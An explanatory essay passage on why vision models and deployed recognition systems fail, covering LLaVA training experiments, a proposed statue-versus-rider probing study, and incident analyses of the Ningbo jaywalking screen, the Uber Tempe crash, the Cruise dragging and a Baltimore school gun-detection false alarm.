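A training experiment gives better evidence. The researchers removed certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, from the paired images and texts used to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model. Its image network had already learned these concepts as ImageNet labels, and its language model knew the words. After this training, the model named the missing concepts in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. It described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust. This means much of the information about the pizza's appearance had reached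 the language model, but the name had not.

Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 LLaVA models with different image encoders. Models whose image and word embeddings were more similar tended to do better on Winoground and on counting the legs of altered animals. On two tests of visual reasoning, there was almost no relationship. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that making the embeddings more similar would reduce the failures. The image encoders' training data could also have affected both the similarity and the scores.

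The paper predicts that size alone won't remove the misalignment. That may be true, but the failures can still become less common, as GPT-4.1's large improvement on Winoground shows. Any model's training captions probably include the word "statue", but they may lack the idea that an object is real, because people rarely mention it.

### An experiment to separate the causes

To compare these explanations, researchers could photograph bronze and living riders, each with and without a pedestal, from several distances. They would ask a vision-language model what each picture shows, and use a probe to check whether the model's image embedding distinguishes bronze from skin. The backgrounds would have to match so that the probe couldn't rely on them.

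| Main cause | Expected result | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The pedestal affects answers for distant riders but hardly for close ones | Telling the model that statues are common here |
| Pedestal as a shortcut | A living rider on a pedestal becomes a "statue", even close up | Training pictures of living people on pedestals |
| Material erased in training | The probe fails even on close-ups | Training the picture network to name materials |
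| Incomplete captions | The probe works better than a comparison with sentences | Captions that name the material |
| Single look | Enlarged crops help more than longer reasoning | Letting the model inspect details again |
| Unused information | The probe is right where the answer is wrong | Retraining only the language part |

A model could match several rows, in which case trying the remedies would show which cause matters most. Outsiders can run the full experiment only on open models, because a probe needs access to the embeddings. With a closed model such as GPT-5, they can vary the pedestal, the distance and the crops, but they can't tell whether the model erased the information or kept it without using it.

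## Failures in systems in use

In a system in use, the image classifier is usually one of several parts. Others track objects over time, add data from other sensors and apply rules about what to do, and people may check the result. A fault in any of these can look like a failure to recognise something. An accident investigator has only the scene as it happened and cannot change one detail to test its effect, as a researcher can by photographing the same rider with and without a pedestal. The system's records of what it detected and when may help.

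### A face on the side of a bus

In November 2018, a public screen at a junction in the Chinese city of Ningbo showed the face of Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the air-conditioner maker Gree Electric Appliances, with text saying she had crossed on a red light. Dong wasn't there. Shen explains in *Facial recognition camera catches top businesswoman "jaywalking"* that the camera had captured her face from an advertisement on a passing bus. Li reports in *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking* that many Chinese cities had begun using such cameras and screens to shame jaywalkers. Engadget (2018) reports that the screen also displayed Dong's government ID and her name, with the wrong surname.

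The system had matched the face to the right woman but mistook a picture of her for her presence at the junction. If the face detector could output only "face" or "no face", then "face" was the better output, and under the PASCAL VOC rules on photorealistic posters it would have counted as a correct detection of a person. The rule that treated a detected face as an offence was at least as much to blame. A further check could have tested whether the face belonged to a walking body or was moving along with a bus. A depth sensor could also have helped, as it did for the robot that reached for a pictured bottle.

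The Ningbo traffic police admitted the mistake, deleted the record and said they had upgraded the system to prevent similar errors. Engadget said it was unclear what they could have done about this problem. Any of the checks above would be a plausible upgrade, but the announcement doesn't show that the police added one or that it worked.

### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

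| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
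| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The system detected the woman early and kept detecting her, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. That error alone need not have killed her, since a car should avoid bicycles and other vehicles too. The software did more harm by ignoring her earlier positions whenever the label changed. A program needs at least two positions to work out speed and direction, so after each change the software treated her as standing still. When a label lasted a little longer, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. In both cases, it failed to predict that she would walk across the road.

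This resembles the errors in which a classifier relies more on the surroundings than on the object, except that here engineers had written part of the expectation into the software as a rule. According to the NTSB, the design didn't account for jaywalkers. The software didn't assign an assumed destination to pedestrians who were outside a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

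The crash is weak evidence about image classifiers. In the NTSB's timeline, the first label came from radar and all the others from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The system generally also used its cameras to label objects, so better image recognition might have helped. But in the recording from its forward camera, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, when the car was about 38 metres away, based on the speeds in the timeline.

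The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared but could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. From 44.6 miles an hour, the car would travel about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before it stopped. The total of 42 metres is slightly more than the distance left when the woman appeared on camera. When the lidar label first changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, the car still had about 50 metres. A correct prediction of her path at that moment would have left just enough room, if the brakes had responded without delay.

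The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within these limits. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause to prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently. The system did not warn the person in the driver's seat when the pause began. After the pause, it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

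Uber's system also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's maker, had installed. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so they don't show that Volvo's camera would have recognised a woman in a dark coat at night.

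The NTSB named the human operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or lessen the impact. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing causes.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate for a crash its engineers had already studied, so it provides little evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar case.

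### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, which ran over her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, and included a partly redacted version of Exponent's review in a filing with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

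Before the first collision, the taxi's system had detected the woman, labelled her correctly and tracked her across the road. Within a second after that collision, it was labelling her only intermittently, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the taxi reached her. The taxi braked because the system detected something in the road ahead, but it slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles an hour before hitting her.

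At that moment, the woman was so close to the taxi that its lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software used the last available positions to locate the impact, and wrongly classified it as a side collision. The taxi was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but its digital map had the lane's edge wrong, so it stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on with the woman underneath.

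Exponent concludes that the unstable label did not contribute to this second movement, because after a collision the software treats anything that isn't a vehicle or another large object as a possible person. The wrong estimate of the woman's position and the map both contributed, so the failure had more to do with locating a hidden person than with classifying her.

The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of the wide-angle camera on the taxi's left side from the impact until the final stop. The system briefly detected the legs but neither labelled nor tracked them. Feet and lower legs alone are hard for a classifier to recognize as a person, though PASCAL VOC's annotators would have counted even a lone foot as one.

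Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the pedestrian should never have "vanished" from the system's picture of the street. The system had tracked her until another car hit her a few feet away, so it had good reason to assume that she was still nearby. Most of the experiments on hidden objects described earlier use single pictures, in which the visible part is the only evidence. A system in traffic can also use what it saw a second earlier, which may be the best evidence of what is now under the car.

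Koopman and Exponent differ over whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, but she landed in the lane at that moment, which left no time to recognise her. Exponent adds that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. That is hard to reconcile with its own figure, because the first collision came 2.9 seconds before the second and would have left about two seconds to spare. Koopman seems right that the system's failure to treat the first collision as a warning mattered. Exponent may also be right that many human drivers would have hit her, because it assumes they need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

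Nobody had a chance to overrule the second movement because Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi when it was already pulling over. The taxi stopped early only because a wheel was slipping against the woman's body, and the software treated the slipping as a fault in the car. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In its filing, as described by the NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise acknowledged that its cars could make the unwanted manoeuvre after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground.

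### A crisp packet and a cancelled alarm

A more recent case began with a false alarm that people caught within two minutes. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, a program that searches pictures from their security cameras for guns. On 20 October 2025, it raised an alert about Taki Allen, a student sitting outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

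- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sends the alert.
- 7:05–7:06 p.m.: Safety staff review it and cancel it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first police officer arrives.

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found an empty crisp packet.

A company spokesperson said the program raised the alert because the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image made it look like a gun. The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the packet. The inspector general also described an unidentified item, held near Allen's hip, that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Both accounts could be partly right, since a detector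 might respond to the hand and the object together. Editing the same footage to cover the packet or move the hand, then running the program again, would help show what caused the alert.

The image model made the first mistake, but it didn't send the police. The district relies on staff to check each alert, and they checked this one correctly. The principal had received the same alert as a text message, opened the video and enlarged it. According to the inspector general, zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the message that the alert had been cancelled, and the principal noticed it only after police had cleared the grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, although only the safety staff were supposed to act on it. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, moving staff from text messages to the Omnilert app and holding training twice a year.

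### From incidents to rates

One incident is enough to prove that a failure can happen. To find out how often it happens, an investigator also needs the number of times it could have happened:

$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{\text{failures}}{\text{opportunities to fail}}$$

News reports and accident investigations describe some of the failures but hardly any of the occasions when a system could have failed. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but a trip on an empty road doesn't test whether the software can handle a jaywalker. One fatal failure would be a rate of 10% if people had crossed in front of the cars away from a crosswalk ten times, and 0.1% if they had done so 1,000 times. Without a count of such crossings, nobody outside the company can tell which figure is closer, and either estimate would be very uncertain because it is based on one event.

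Counts of these failures are also incomplete. Dong Mingzhu is famous, so people noticed her face on the screen and shared the picture. A stranger's face from another advertisement might have gone unnoticed. Missed detections are even easier to overlook, because a person who crosses on red and isn't detected by a jaywalking camera is unlikely to complain.

The inspector general found that Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% of them required staff to notify the police. This suggests that nearly every alert was about something harmless, though it isn't exactly a false-alarm rate, because an alert about a real gun, such as one on a police officer's belt, might also need no response.

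The same alerts look infrequent when counted per camera. If "thousands" means 5,000 alerts in two years, and the district had about 7,000 cameras, as it reported (the inspector general counted 9,500), each camera would have raised an alert about once every three years. Guns in schools are so rare that nearly every alert can be wrong even if the detector seldom errs, as with the horse statues in a photo library. In a school, however, a mistaken alert can bring armed police.

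Raising the threshold for alerts usually reduces false alarms, such as those caused by crisp packets, but makes the system miss more guns. Omnilert also failed to detect the gun used in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, according to a Baltimore Sun report republished by ArcaMax. A lower threshold would not have helped if no camera had a clear view of the gun.

To deal with false alarms, Uber made its car wait before braking, which made a late detection more dangerous. Baltimore County accepted false alarms and relied on people to sort them from real ones, which works only if everyone who receives a false alert also learns that it was false. With 99 harmless alerts for every one that matters, reviewers may also come to expect the next one to be harmless.

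The district could calculate a proper false-alarm rate from its own records by sorting the cancelled alerts into real guns and other objects. Measuring how often the system misses guns would be harder, since even a large sample of ordinary school footage would contain hardly any. The district would have to stage tests in which people carry imitation guns past the cameras at known times, in different light and with the guns partly hidden by bags or coats.
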